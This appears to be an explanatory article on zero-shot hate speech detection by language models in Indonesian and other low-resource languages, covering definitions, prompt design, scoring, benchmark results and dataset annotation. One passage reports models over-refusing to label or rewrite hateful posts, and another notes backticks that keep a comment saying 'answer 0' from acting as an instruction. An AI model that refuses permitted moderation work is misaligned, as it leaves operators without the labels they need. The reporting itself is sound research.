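# Zero-shot detection of hate speech by large language models in low-resource languages, compared with English

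## What is zero-shot hate speech detection, and which languages are low-resource?

Zero-shot hate speech detection means asking a large language model, in ordinary words, whether a text is hateful, without first showing it any labelled examples. For example, an invented Indonesian post might read "Orang dari agama itu tidak boleh masuk ke sini" ("People of that religion may not come in here"). *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) discusses an English sentence with nearly the same content. A user could give the model the post and ask, "Is this post hate speech? Answer yes or no". On most readings the right answer is yes, because the post would keep people out for their religion, but it contains no swear word, slur or threat that a word filter could catch.

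Before large language models, building an automatic hate speech detector required people to read and label posts, usually thousands of them. Most of the resulting datasets are in English, and many languages have none. Zero-shot detection needs no labelled posts, so it seems well suited to those languages. Whether it is as accurate in them as in English is a separate and important question.

By June 2026, Meta had handed half of all human review requests to large language models, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The company wanted the models to handle nine in ten tasks by the end of the year, though only for certain types of content (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). Meta trained these systems partly on past decisions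 by human reviewers, so they are not strictly zero-shot, but such decisions are presumably scarce in the same languages where labelled data is scarce. Meta told the Guardian in November that in its own tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Employees told the same newspaper that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). On 1 October, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, opened a public consultation that invites comment on research on low-resource languages, among other topics (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

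### Hate speech and toxicity

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Protected groups are defined by traits such as religion, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Das and colleagues point out that international human rights law has no comprehensive definition of hate speech, so they use the wording of a United Nations strategy, which covers attacks and pejorative or discriminatory language about people "on the basis of who they are".

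The platforms' rules differ from this and from each other in ways that would change the label on some posts. In the versions that Das and colleagues collected, Meta prohibits a "direct attack against people rather than concepts or institutions", so a post may mock a doctrine but not its believers. YouTube's rule depends on whether content "incites hatred or violence". LinkedIn's is broader and includes calls for discriminatory action. The Indonesian post above clearly violates LinkedIn's rule, but it violates YouTube's only if a call to shut people out counts as inciting hatred. The lists of traits also vary. Caste appears in all the platform definitions that Das and colleagues quote, while immigration status appears only in TikTok's. YouTube's includes age and veteran status but doesn't mention disability.

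The legal treatment of hate speech also varies by country. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) notes that free speech law in the United States protects hate speech, while many other countries define it narrowly, as speech that targets minorities in ways that incite violence or social unrest. A model that must answer yes or no about an Indonesian post therefore has to apply some definition of hate speech, even when the prompt doesn't give one.

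Toxicity is broader than hate speech and covers any rude, insulting or threatening language, whoever the target is. "Maybe he is a cheapskate", another example sentence from Das and colleagues, is mildly toxic but is not hate speech, because stinginess is not a protected trait and the writer does not tie it to one. A sentence calling all people from some country cheapskates would be hate speech. Das and colleagues use "abusive language" to mean roughly what toxicity means here, and describe hate speech as a type of it.

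That nesting is convenient but not quite right, as their own example shows. They class the sentence about keeping out people of a certain religion as hate speech but also as free of abusive language. A detector built to find toxicity will tend to miss hate speech that is politely worded, and it will also flag friends swearing at each other. Some studies measure toxicity and others measure hate speech, and a good score on toxicity is weak evidence that a model can detect hate speech.

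Researchers have not distinguished hate speech from offensive language consistently. Some datasets class racist and sexist remarks as a type of offensive language, while others give hate speech its own label, and Das and colleagues found posts that one study had labelled as hate speech and another as merely abusive. The number of labels also varies. Some datasets have three (hateful, offensive, neither), and others record whom the post attacks and how directly. These finer schemes hold more information, but they need more labelled posts and more careful labelling, which are harder to get in a language where few people have done any labelling. Most comparisons across languages therefore use only two labels. Disagreement between labellers is another difficulty.

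### Two kinds of detector

For some years the standard hate speech detector has been a fine-tuned encoder, a model from the BERT family (named after a language model that Google released in 2018) that is smaller than a large language model. Its developers first train it on a large amount of plain text, from which it learns how words are used together. Someone then trains it further on posts that people have labelled as hateful or not. The encoder turns each post into a list of numbers, a last layer turns those numbers into a score for each label, and training adjusts the whole model until the scores fit the human labels. The finished model only assigns these labels, using the patterns it learned from the labelled posts.

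An instruction-tuned model is a large language model that its developers have further trained to follow requests written in ordinary language. It can write a label for a post as text, without being trained on the dataset that the post comes from. If a platform adds caste to its list of protected traits, the operator of a fine-tuned encoder may well need newly labelled posts, whereas the user of an instruction-tuned model can add a line to the request. However, the model's answer can change with the wording of the request.

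Even without labelled examples, a large language model is not neutral, because it has learned a notion of hate speech from its training text and its developers' safety training, much of both in English. Researchers can at least inspect the encoder's notion of hate speech by reading the labelled posts it was trained on.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

"Zero-shot" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse because both refer to detecting hate speech in a language without labelled data from that language.

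In zero-shot prompting, a person gives an instruction-tuned model an instruction and a text to label, but no labelled examples in any language. The Indonesian post at the beginning was given to a model this way. If the request includes a few labelled examples, it is few-shot prompting.

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is a different procedure and uses a different kind of model, an encoder pretrained on plain text in many languages. A researcher fine-tunes the encoder on labelled posts in one of those languages, typically English, and then applies it unchanged to posts in another, such as Indonesian. This can work because such encoders tend to represent sentences of similar meaning with similar numbers, whatever their language, so a boundary learned between hateful and harmless English posts also separates Indonesian ones to some extent. "Zero" refers to the number of labelled Indonesian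 examples used in training, although there may be tens of thousands in English.

In older papers, "zero-shot" generally means transfer, as it still does in some recent ones. In their 2026 survey, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity define the technique of "zero-shot learning" as cross-lingual work without data in the target language. They list English, Italian, Spanish, German, Arabic, Greek and Turkish for it, but no Southeast Asian or sub-Saharan African language.

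Transfer scores and prompting scores should be reported separately because they depend on different things. A transfer score depends heavily on the English dataset used to train the encoder. If that dataset is full of slurs against American minorities, the encoder will be geared to detecting their Indonesian equivalents and may have little basis for recognising an insult about a local sect. A prompting score depends on the large model and the prompt. A score from a 2020 transfer experiment, whether low or high, is therefore no evidence of how well prompting works in Indonesian.

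Even in prompting, "zero-shot" means only that the user supplied no labelled examples. If a model was trained on much of the public web, its training data may include the posts in a public test set, along with their labels. Its developers may also have trained it on moderation tasks. Outsiders usually cannot rule out either possibility. Such exposure is presumably most likely for well-known English datasets, in which case some of the measured advantage of English could come from memorization.

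### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text or labelled data for training and testing models, however many people speak it. The term is relative, and authors use it loosely. Das and colleagues apply it to languages with considerably fewer online resources than English, and they discuss low-resource languages continent by continent, including Europe. By this definition, almost every language except English is low-resource, at least for hate speech data.

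A low-resource language can be short of three kinds of data. A model needs a large amount of plain text to learn the language. Fine-tuning an encoder also requires posts that people have labelled for hate, and testing any detector requires further labelled posts. Zero-shot prompting removes the need for labelled training posts, but not for plain text or labelled test posts. Without test data, nobody can say how well the prompting worked in that language.

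Indonesian text is plentiful on the web, since roughly 200 million or more people speak the language and Indonesia's schools, government and most of its press use it. Researchers still often call it low-resource because it has much less labelled data than English and because results have been poor. In their survey, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity draw on earlier experiments to name Indonesian, Arabic, Amharic and Swahili as languages in which hate speech models do badly. But the survey also lists Indonesian among the languages covered by several established techniques, including BERT-based classifiers, so labelled Indonesian posts do exist and it might be fairer to call the language medium-resource.

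The label "low-resource" fits Javanese and Sundanese, the two largest regional languages of Indonesia, far better than it fits Indonesian. Each has tens of millions of speakers, more than many national languages of Europe. But their speakers learn to write chiefly in Indonesian and mostly use it in public, so the written record in Javanese and Sundanese is small. The Indonesian Wikipedia has several hundred thousand articles, while the Javanese and Sundanese ones have tens of thousands each. This shortage also affects work on Indonesian, because people mix languages within a post (code-mixing), and a sentence classed as Indonesian in a dataset may contain an insult in Javanese.

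Measuring coverage by speakers can hide how many languages a system leaves out. Meta (2026) announced in March that its newer moderation systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered around 80 languages. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, restated this as 98% of the languages that people online speak, a much larger claim that Meta did not make. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have few speakers, so a system could leave out the great majority of them and still reach 98% of people. It may also work poorly in some of the languages it covers.

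A language's resources also include people who can read the posts. In 2018, anti-Muslim propaganda spread on Facebook in Sri Lanka before and during deadly riots. A consultancy that Facebook later hired found that the company had had "only two resource persons" to review content in Sinhala, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a commentary from a civil-society network. Even a mediocre model might improve on that, but there would be almost nobody to notice its mistakes.

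### How to score a detector

Every figure for accuracy in this field comes from comparing a model's labels with human ones, and with two labels there are four possible outcomes. Write TP for the number of hateful posts that the model flags, FN for the hateful posts that it misses, FP for the harmless posts that it flags by mistake, and TN for the harmless posts that it leaves alone. Then:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

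Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall the share of hateful posts that the model flags. A model can buy one with the other: flag everything and recall is perfect, flag only the single most blatant post and precision probably is. F1 combines the two in such a way that it stays close to the lower one. It has a counterpart for the non-hateful class, which comes from swapping the roles of the classes and equals 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so that each class counts equally, however many posts it has:

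Macro-F1 = (F1 of the hateful class + F1 of the non-hateful class) / 2

The reason for going to this trouble becomes clear with a test set of 100 texts, 25 hateful and 75 harmless, and a model that always answers "not hateful". It is right 75 times, so its accuracy is 75%, which sounds respectable for a model that has not read anything. Its F1 on the hateful class is 0, because it finds no hateful text. On the non-hateful class its precision is 75/100 and its recall 75/75, which gives an F1 of 0.857. The macro-F1 is half of that, 0.429. Two other ways of not reading the texts make useful comparisons, with the coin toss scored at its expected counts:

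| Strategy | Accuracy | F1, hateful | F1, non-hateful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not hateful" | 75% | 0 | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.467 |
| Always "hateful" | 25% | 0.400 | 0 | 0.200 |

A model that never flags anything has much higher accuracy than a coin flip but a lower macro-F1. A macro-F1 of 0.5 on a set like this is barely better than chance. Some papers instead report a weighted F1, in which the larger class counts for more. The model that never flags anything would get a weighted F1 of 0.643, and a reader who mistook this for a macro-F1 would think the model had learnt something.

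Macro-F1 on a test set is not enough to predict how well a detector would work on a platform, because hateful posts are much rarer there than in most test sets. The share of hateful posts in a stream or dataset is its base rate. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are hateful, and a detector has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, which would be decent performance. It flags 800 of the 1,000 hateful posts and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged posts are hateful, a precision of about 14%.

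On the test set of 25 hateful and 75 harmless texts, the same detector with the same two error rates would have a precision of about 84%, because harmless texts make up a smaller share of the test set than of the larger stream. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for even half of the flagged posts in the stream to be hateful. Precision measured on a dataset rich in hate speech is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. Recall and the false-alarm rate change less between the two, provided that the posts are of a similar kind.

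A single score also doesn't show which sentences a model gets wrong, so researchers use functional tests, each a set of short sentences written to check one ability, such as handling negation. A model that flags both "I hate those people" and "I don't hate those people" fails such a test, even if its macro-F1 is high.

Meta's figure of 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans is relative, and the company's statement, as Harrison Dupré quotes it, includes neither the human error rate nor a breakdown by language. If the average runs over all posts, the languages with the most posts dominate it, and it would hardly change if moderation in Sundanese got much worse.

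## How is a language model asked to label a post, and how much does the wording matter?

A macro-F1 score for zero-shot prompting depends on the model, the instruction, the answers the instruction permits, and the rule that turns the model's reply into a label. Changing the instruction, the permitted answers, or the rule changes some of the labels, occasionally more than a quarter of them, even for the same model and posts.

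### The parts of a labelling prompt

Most chat models take two kinds of input. The system instruction comes from whoever runs the model and applies to everything that follows, while the user message contains the request. A labelling program typically puts general rules in the system instruction and sends each post in a fresh user message, so one post cannot influence the label of the next.

*IndoToxic2024* (Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues, 2024) used a very short prompt to label Indonesian posts. The system instruction was "You may only respond with either a 0 or a 1". The user message asked in English whether the Indonesian text was hate speech, repeated that 1 meant yes and 0 meant no, and ended with the post. In some runs, it also described the person whose label the model had to match. The prompt did not define hate speech, although the study adopts the definition used by Indonesia's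 National Human Rights Commission, which requires an intention to incite violence, death and social unrest. The model therefore had to use whatever concept of hate speech it had already learned, which may well be broader.

*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of Urdu written in Latin letters, uses a longer prompt. Its system instruction assigns the model the role of a "hate speech detection assistant", describes the two classes and states that each comment will be enclosed in triple backticks. The backticks help the model tell the comment from the instructions, which matters if a comment itself contains something like "answer 0". Class 1 includes offensive language as well as hate speech, so the model is detecting toxicity rather than only hate speech. If a comment mixes content from both classes, the model must "choose the dominant tone", so a long friendly comment with one hateful sentence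 should get a 0, which is probably not what a moderator would want.

A prompt can allow more than two answers. The toxicity prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) offers four lettered options, from "very toxic" to "not toxic", including "hard to say". It defines toxicity by how likely the comment is to make someone leave the discussion. One version also shows the earlier comment that the post replies to. This context can determine the label of a short post, since "Send them all back" may refer to refugees or a delivery of shoes.

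### From reply to label

The simplest way to get a label is to let the model write its answer and have a program search the reply for a permitted word, digit or letter. The program must match the format of the reply. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, it takes the first letter of the reply for some prompts and the last letter for others. A careless search produces errors that look like the model's own. For example, a search for "hateful" also matches "non-hateful".

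It is also possible to skip the written reply. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could produce next. Anyone with access to these probabilities can compare the permitted answers directly:

Score = P("1") / (P("1") + P("0"))

If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.45 and "0" a probability of 0.30, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The usual rule is to label a post hateful if its score is above 0.5, but an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold to 0.8 without changing the prompt. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested an interface that reads answers from unmodified Qwen models in this way. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses the probability of the "hate" class as its outcome,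 which can reveal shifts too small to change a label.

Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so researchers ask for a confidence figure in the reply instead. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) required a prediction on one line and a confidence from 0 to 100 on the next. Asking for confidence can also change the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), it raised the share of tweets that models labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share they labeled hate speech by 1 point.

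Some replies contain no label. Safety training teaches models not to produce hateful text, and it may also make them refuse to judge it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, treats this over-refusal as one reason zero-shot classification is not robust enough for high-stakes automated decisions. Refusal rates vary widely. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) used software that forces replies into a set structure because Mistral-7B refused so often. Reiter and colleagues had only one unusable reply in 756,000.

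Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology describe other remedies. Bunovska (2026), in *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, limited the output to a single token, 0 or 1, so the model could not refuse. Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, retried up to four times when a reply was unreadable, and excluded the text if the retries failed. He excluded only one text across 36 set-ups, because the model had misspelt the word "prediction".

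Refusals are more frequent when the model has to write something. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of requests to rewrite hateful English posts in a harmless form, depending on the model and dataset. Comparable figures for labelling posts in Indonesian or Urdu are hard to find. A refusal may also take a different form in another language. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), where the task was to repeat a text, DeepSeek returned an error code when prompted in Chinese, which a program that only looks for English apologies would miss.

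How a researcher counts refusals can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a test set has 100 hateful posts, and a model refuses to label 20 of them and flags 64 of the other 80. Recall is 80% if the researcher excludes the refusals, 64% if they count them as "not hateful", and 84% if they count them as flags, on the theory that only nasty posts provoke a refusal. The researcher can avoid this choice by forcing the model to answer, but the answer may be little better than a guess.

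### Ways of wording the question

By 2023, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy had shown that both the model and the formulation of the prompt significantly affect zero-shot results, as Bunovska summarises their work. The widest comparison of wordings outside English is that of Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, who tried fourteen zero-shot prompts. These are the main types:

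| Type | What the prompt asks or adds |
|---|---|
| Bare question | Is the comment hateful, yes or no? |
| Classification | Classify the comment as hateful or non-hateful |
| Definition | A sentence that defines hate speech and lists protected traits |
| Contrast | Definitions of hate speech, toxic language and offensive language side by side |
| Steps | Look for a target group, then for hostility, then conclude |
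| Role | The model is a community moderator who enforces a hate speech policy |
| Cultural cue | The name of the language, and a request to consider its speakers' idioms and norms |
| Inference | Does the post entail the statement that it contains hate speech? |
| Translation | Translate the post into English, then classify it |

Other prompts asked the model to identify the target or consider the context, and several combined two types. The "steps" prompt resembles chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the model could not do that here because the prompt forbade explanations and the program cut the reply off after ten tokens. The same limit applied to the translation prompt. Poor results from these prompts are therefore weak evidence against letting a model reason or translate at length.

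Ghorbanpour and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, as did Susanto and colleagues. Writing the instructions in the language of the post avoids a switch of language, but the model has probably had less training in following instructions in that language, and the translated terms may not mean quite the same. The usual Indonesian term for hate speech, "ujaran kebencian", has associations with criminal law that the English term lacks for many readers. Since Ghorbanpour and colleagues did not vary the language of the prompt, their results do not show which works better.

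### Fourteen prompts in eight languages

The four models were Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Qwen2.5 and BloomZ, with 7 billion each, and Aya-101, with 13 billion. Ghorbanpour and colleagues had dropped three other models that did not follow instructions reliably. They tested the four on 2,000 texts per language, or fewer for Arabic and French, and trained two encoders, XLM-T and mDeBERTa, on the rest of each dataset. They ran each prompt three times and swapped the order of "yes" and "no", because models can be biased towards whichever comes first.

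The researchers also used HateCheck, a set of functional tests available in every language they studied except Turkish. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage for the best zero-shot prompt and the better encoder. It names the prompts that scored highest on real posts, but a different prompt often scored highest on the functional tests.

| Language | Best prompt on real posts (model) | Real posts: prompting | Real posts: encoder | Functional tests: prompting | Functional tests: encoder |
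|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Translation (Qwen) | 64.8 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 67.9 |
| Portuguese | Role and steps (Qwen) | 73.4 | 73.2 | 83.4 | 58.9 |
| Hindi | Contrast (Qwen) | 53.8 | 59.2 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
| Arabic | Inference (Qwen) | 70.6 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 25.5 |
| French | Inference (BloomZ, Qwen) | 55.6 | 51.6 | 84.6 | 26.6 |
| Italian | Contrast (Llama) | 75.9 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 54.1 |
| German | Bare question (Aya) | 67.5 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 74.4 |
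| Turkish | Classification (Llama) | 76.2 | 92.7 | – | – |

On real posts, the encoders scored clearly higher than prompting in Spanish, Turkish and German, and higher by a smaller margin in Hindi and Italian. The German set is adversarial, meaning its makers assembled it to make detectors fail. The two methods tied in Portuguese and Arabic. Prompting scored higher in French, but neither method worked well there. Only 11% of the French posts and 12% of the Hindi posts are hateful, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a macro-F1 of about 47 in either language.

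The amount of training data explains part of the pattern. The researchers had over 35,000 Turkish posts to train on but fewer than 2,000 Arabic ones.

Prompting beat the encoders on the functional tests in every language, often by a wide margin. Part of the gap arose because the encoders failed. About 69% of the sentences in the English HateCheck are hateful, and if the translations have a similar mix, a detector that never flags anything would score about 24. The Hindi, Arabic and French encoders scored between 25 and 27, so they probably flagged almost nothing. They had learnt from tweets, at most 23% of which were hateful, and the short invented sentences in the tests look quite different from tweets. The language models did succeed on the tests, since 84.6 in French is far higher than any constant answer would score. But functional tests consist of tidy sentences whose meaning is clear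 without knowledge of local events, and success on them did not carry over to real posts.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues also trained XLM-T on samples of 10 to 2,000 labelled posts to find how many it needed to outperform the best prompt, which could include labelled examples. It needed 100 to 200 posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, prompting still matched or beat XLM-T at 2,000 posts. XLM-T had already been trained on 198 million tweets in more than 30 languages, so a language absent from those tweets might need more labelled posts.

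These comparisons make prompting look better than it is, because the researchers chose the best prompt by its score on the test data. With fourteen prompts and four models, they had 56 scores to choose from in each language, and some of the top scores were presumably due partly to luck. Someone starting on a new language would not know which prompt to pick. In Spanish, Qwen's best prompt scored 64.8 on real posts, but the average over its fourteen prompts works out at 53.8. Choosing a good prompt requires labelled posts, and in Spanish a couple of hundred of those would be enough to train an encoder that matches the best prompt.

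The best prompt is also hard to predict from results in other languages or on other datasets. Six different prompts scored highest in at least one of the eight languages. For Llama in Spanish, the bare question scored highest of the fourteen prompts on functional tests (86.4) but lowest on real posts (40.1). Asking the same model to "classify" the comment raised the score on real posts to 63.1, although the two requests mean practically the same thing.

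The inference prompt was Qwen's best in Arabic and French, but it scored only 8.5 in Portuguese. Flagging every Portuguese post would have scored about 24. To score so far below that, Qwen must have reversed most of its answers or given replies that the program could not read and counted as errors. A prompt can therefore score badly because the replies are in the wrong format, whether or not the model understands the posts.

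Most of the eight languages are not strictly low-resource, and none is from Southeast Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are probably a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Newer models still do better on invented sentences than on real posts, though. In English, Paschalides and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck but only 0.682 on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, with the dataset's definition in the prompt. DistilBERT, a small encoder, scored at least 0.80 on those comments after training on others from the same dataset, but did much worse on datasets it had not trained on.

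### Does a definition help?

Editing the prompt changes a detector's rules only if the model follows the prompt's definition of hate speech over its own. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging, although nearly all of it is in English.

Paschalides and colleagues tested seven models on four datasets, with and without each dataset's own definition and label descriptions in the prompt. Of the 28 comparisons, eight showed a significant gain in macro-F1 when these were included, eight a significant loss, and twelve no clear difference. The definitions changed up to 28% of a model's labels. In one case, a Qwen model changed 21% of its labels, and a third of the changes were corrections while two thirds were new mistakes. Even CoPE, a model trained to apply whatever policy the prompt contains, agreed less with the human labels on three of the four datasets when given the definitions.

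They also split each definition into separate questions, such as whether the text targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, splitting the definition helped in 6 of 30 comparisons and hurt in 11. It at least lets a moderator see which criterion decided the label.

A model can follow a definition and still disagree with the labels, because the people who labelled the posts may not have followed it themselves. Bunovska's thesis addresses this by relabelling HateCheck sentences separately for each of six definitions, taken from Bulgarian and Croatian law, Meta's and Reddit's rules, and an academic framework. With two models of about 3 billion parameters, most definitions moved the models' labels in the right direction. Reddit's definition reduced one model's false-alarm rate by 15 percentage points. However,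 no definition raised F1 by as much as 0.05, and Meta's long policy slightly lowered it for the other model.

Whether a definition helps also depends on the model. In Bateni's thesis, HateCheck's own definition raised the zero-shot macro-F1 of the smallest model, Gemma-2, from 75.0 to 82.5 but did not help the two larger models. Melis and colleagues built definitions from interchangeable parts and found that every definition improved Flan-T5's results. Llama 3 did best with no definition on two of three datasets, possibly because it had seen HateCheck in training. On HateCheck, Mistral improved only with definitions that both listed protected traits and explained that hate speech can be implicit.

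Casanova and colleagues offer an explanation. They asked nine models to describe toxic content in their own words and measured how closely each description matched a dataset's definition. The closer the match, the more accurately a model tended to label that dataset (partial correlation 0.41). Definitions, examples and automatic prompt tuning corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made without them. When the researchers deliberately supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the labels shifted but the models' stated confidence did not fall, so stated confidence cannot be used to detect a badly chosen definition.

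The definition of hate speech that a model applies by default is only partly known. *Which definition of hate speech* (Xiong, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, found that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 identified the group under attack well but misjudged dominance between groups, labelling almost all hostile speech as dominating. The definition used by Indonesia's National Human Rights Commission, like others that depend on the intention to incite, is probably quite different from either model's default. If so, these results suggest that quoting it in the prompt would only partly bring the model's labels into line with it.

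### Changes that ought not to matter

Labels also change when the meaning of the prompt stays the same. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which covers harmful content in general, swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one test set, the swap reduced the share of harmless items that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged from 97% to 33%. On another, Gemma 2 went from flagging too much to missing 46% of what it should have flagged.

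Reiter and colleagues had seven models label the same 3,000 English tweets under twelve task designs, all with the same definitions. The designs differed in whether the models judged offensive language and hate speech together or separately, which they judged first, whether they labelled one tweet at a time or six, and whether they gave a confidence figure. Depending on the model and the design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of this variation came from the choice of model. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

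When the same model repeated the same design, its labels had a median kappa of 0.91, where kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human labellers. People are also sensitive to the design of a labelling task, but less so. The standard deviation of the share of tweets given a particular label was about 3 percentage points for humans across five versions of the task, and nearly 6 for models across the twelve designs.

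Getting the same labels from three runs of one prompt is little evidence that another reasonable prompt would give them too. Researchers can try several prompts to see how much the labels change, but they need posts labelled by speakers of the language to tell which prompt is most accurate.

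## How do native speakers build the test data, and what can it measure?

The labels used to score a model on Indonesian posts come from a few dozen people, and the score depends on who they were, which posts they read and what question they answered. Native speakers do this work because they recognise local slurs and allusions, some of which disappear in translation, as Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity point out.

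### From keywords to labels

Susanto and colleagues began building IndoToxic2024 by compiling a list of words from earlier research, talks with experts and a focus group with representatives of minorities targeted by hate speech in previous Indonesian elections. These minorities were people with disabilities, LGBTQ+ people, Chinese Indonesians, Catholics and other Christians, and two Muslim minorities, the Shia and the Ahmadiyya. Some of the words are ordinary names, such as "tionghoa" (Chinese). Others are spellings an outsider would be unlikely to think of, such as "kr1st3n" for Christian, "eljibiti" for LGBT, and "setanyahu", which joins "setan" (devil) to the name Netanyahu. The list also includes "gila" (crazy) and "buta" (blind), which appear in many harmless posts.

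The team used these words to collect posts from X, Facebook and Instagram and added articles from a fact-checking network. The material runs from September 2023 to January 2024, so it covers the campaign for the February 2024 presidential election but not the vote.

The minority members of the focus group also proposed annotators, who label the texts. There were 19 annotators, including one member of the research team, and 13 were women. Two were Shia or Ahmadiyya, four were Christian, three were of Chinese descent and three were disabled. That is unusually good representation for a hate speech dataset, but only one annotator represented LGBTQ+ Indonesians. They earned 1.5 million rupiah per 1,000 texts, when the average monthly wage was about 3.5 million. To limit the strain, the team spread the work over two and a half months and let people stop, and some finished only part of their share.

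The study adopts the Indonesian human rights commission's definition of hate speech, but its labels measure toxicity, which is broader. Following a codebook of written instructions, annotators decide whether a text "contain[s] toxicity (hate speech)", which equates the two. The codebook defines toxicity as a harsh, impolite or hateful comment that makes the reader want to leave the discussion, excluding jokes among friends. Annotators who answer yes then choose one or more of five types: insult, threat or incitement to violence, profanity, identity attack, and sexually explicit content. Only identity attack comes close to hate speech, and it also includes attacks on a person's appearance. The codebook's example of incitement is a headline about a party provoking its supporters to storm a rival candidate's home, which involves no protected group.

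Before the main work, the annotators practised together in three rounds of 100, 100 and 249 texts. The team clarified the codebook between rounds because agreement was too low. After the third round, agreement reached 0.61 on a measure called Gwet's AC1, and the annotators then worked alone.

### How much agreement is 0.61?

When hate is rare, two annotators agree on most texts simply because both usually answer no. Agreement measures try to subtract this effect:

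Coefficient = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of texts on which the annotators agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa and AC1 both use this formula but estimate e differently. For kappa, e is how often two annotators would agree if each flagged texts at random at their usual rate. If both flag 8% of texts, e is 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.853. For AC1 with two labels, e is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of texts flagged, which gives 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.147. AC1 assumes that people agree by chance only when they are guessing, and that they guess less when nearly every text gets the same label.

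Suppose two annotators read 100 posts. Both flag the same 4, each flags 4 more that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 88, so they agree on 92 posts. The table compares them with a second pair who also agree on 92 posts but each flag half of the 100.

| Posts each annotator flags | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 100 | 92% | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 50 of 100 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

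Kappa nearly halves when hate is rare, even though the annotators disagree no more often. This effect, which statisticians call the kappa paradox, tends to appear once one label covers more than 60% of cases, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. In many hate speech datasets, "not hateful" does. In *A Multi-Labeled Dataset for Indonesian Discourse*, Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2025) recalculated agreement for a well-known English Twitter dataset and got an AC1 of 0.78 but a Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two annotators) of only 0.57.

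AC1 is more stable, but it can overstate agreement. In the first row of the table, the annotators agreed on only 4 of the 12 posts that either of them flagged, and the low kappa reflects this disagreement. Those are the posts that matter for hate speech detection. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing the two coefficients, or judging AC1 on the verbal scale normally used for kappa, where 0.61 counts as "substantial".

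How much agreement 0.61 represents depends on how many of the practice texts were toxic. If 20% were, a figure Susanto and colleagues assume when calculating a sample size, then two annotators agreed on about 73% of texts, and kappa would be about 0.17. An annotator who never flagged anything would have agreed with the others more often, on 80% of texts. The labels still have some value, but 0.61 is weaker evidence that the annotators shared a standard than it seems.

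### IndoDiscourse, the successor

The same team later added annotators and labels, grouped repeated texts and renamed the dataset *IndoDiscourse*, according to its public download page. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not independent evidence. The regrouping also suggests that the 43,692 "texts" of IndoToxic2024 were really labels, with some texts counted several times. IndoDiscourse has 28,477 different texts and about 53,700 labels from 29 annotators. The annotators also marked texts as polarizing if the texts seemed meant to set groups against each other.

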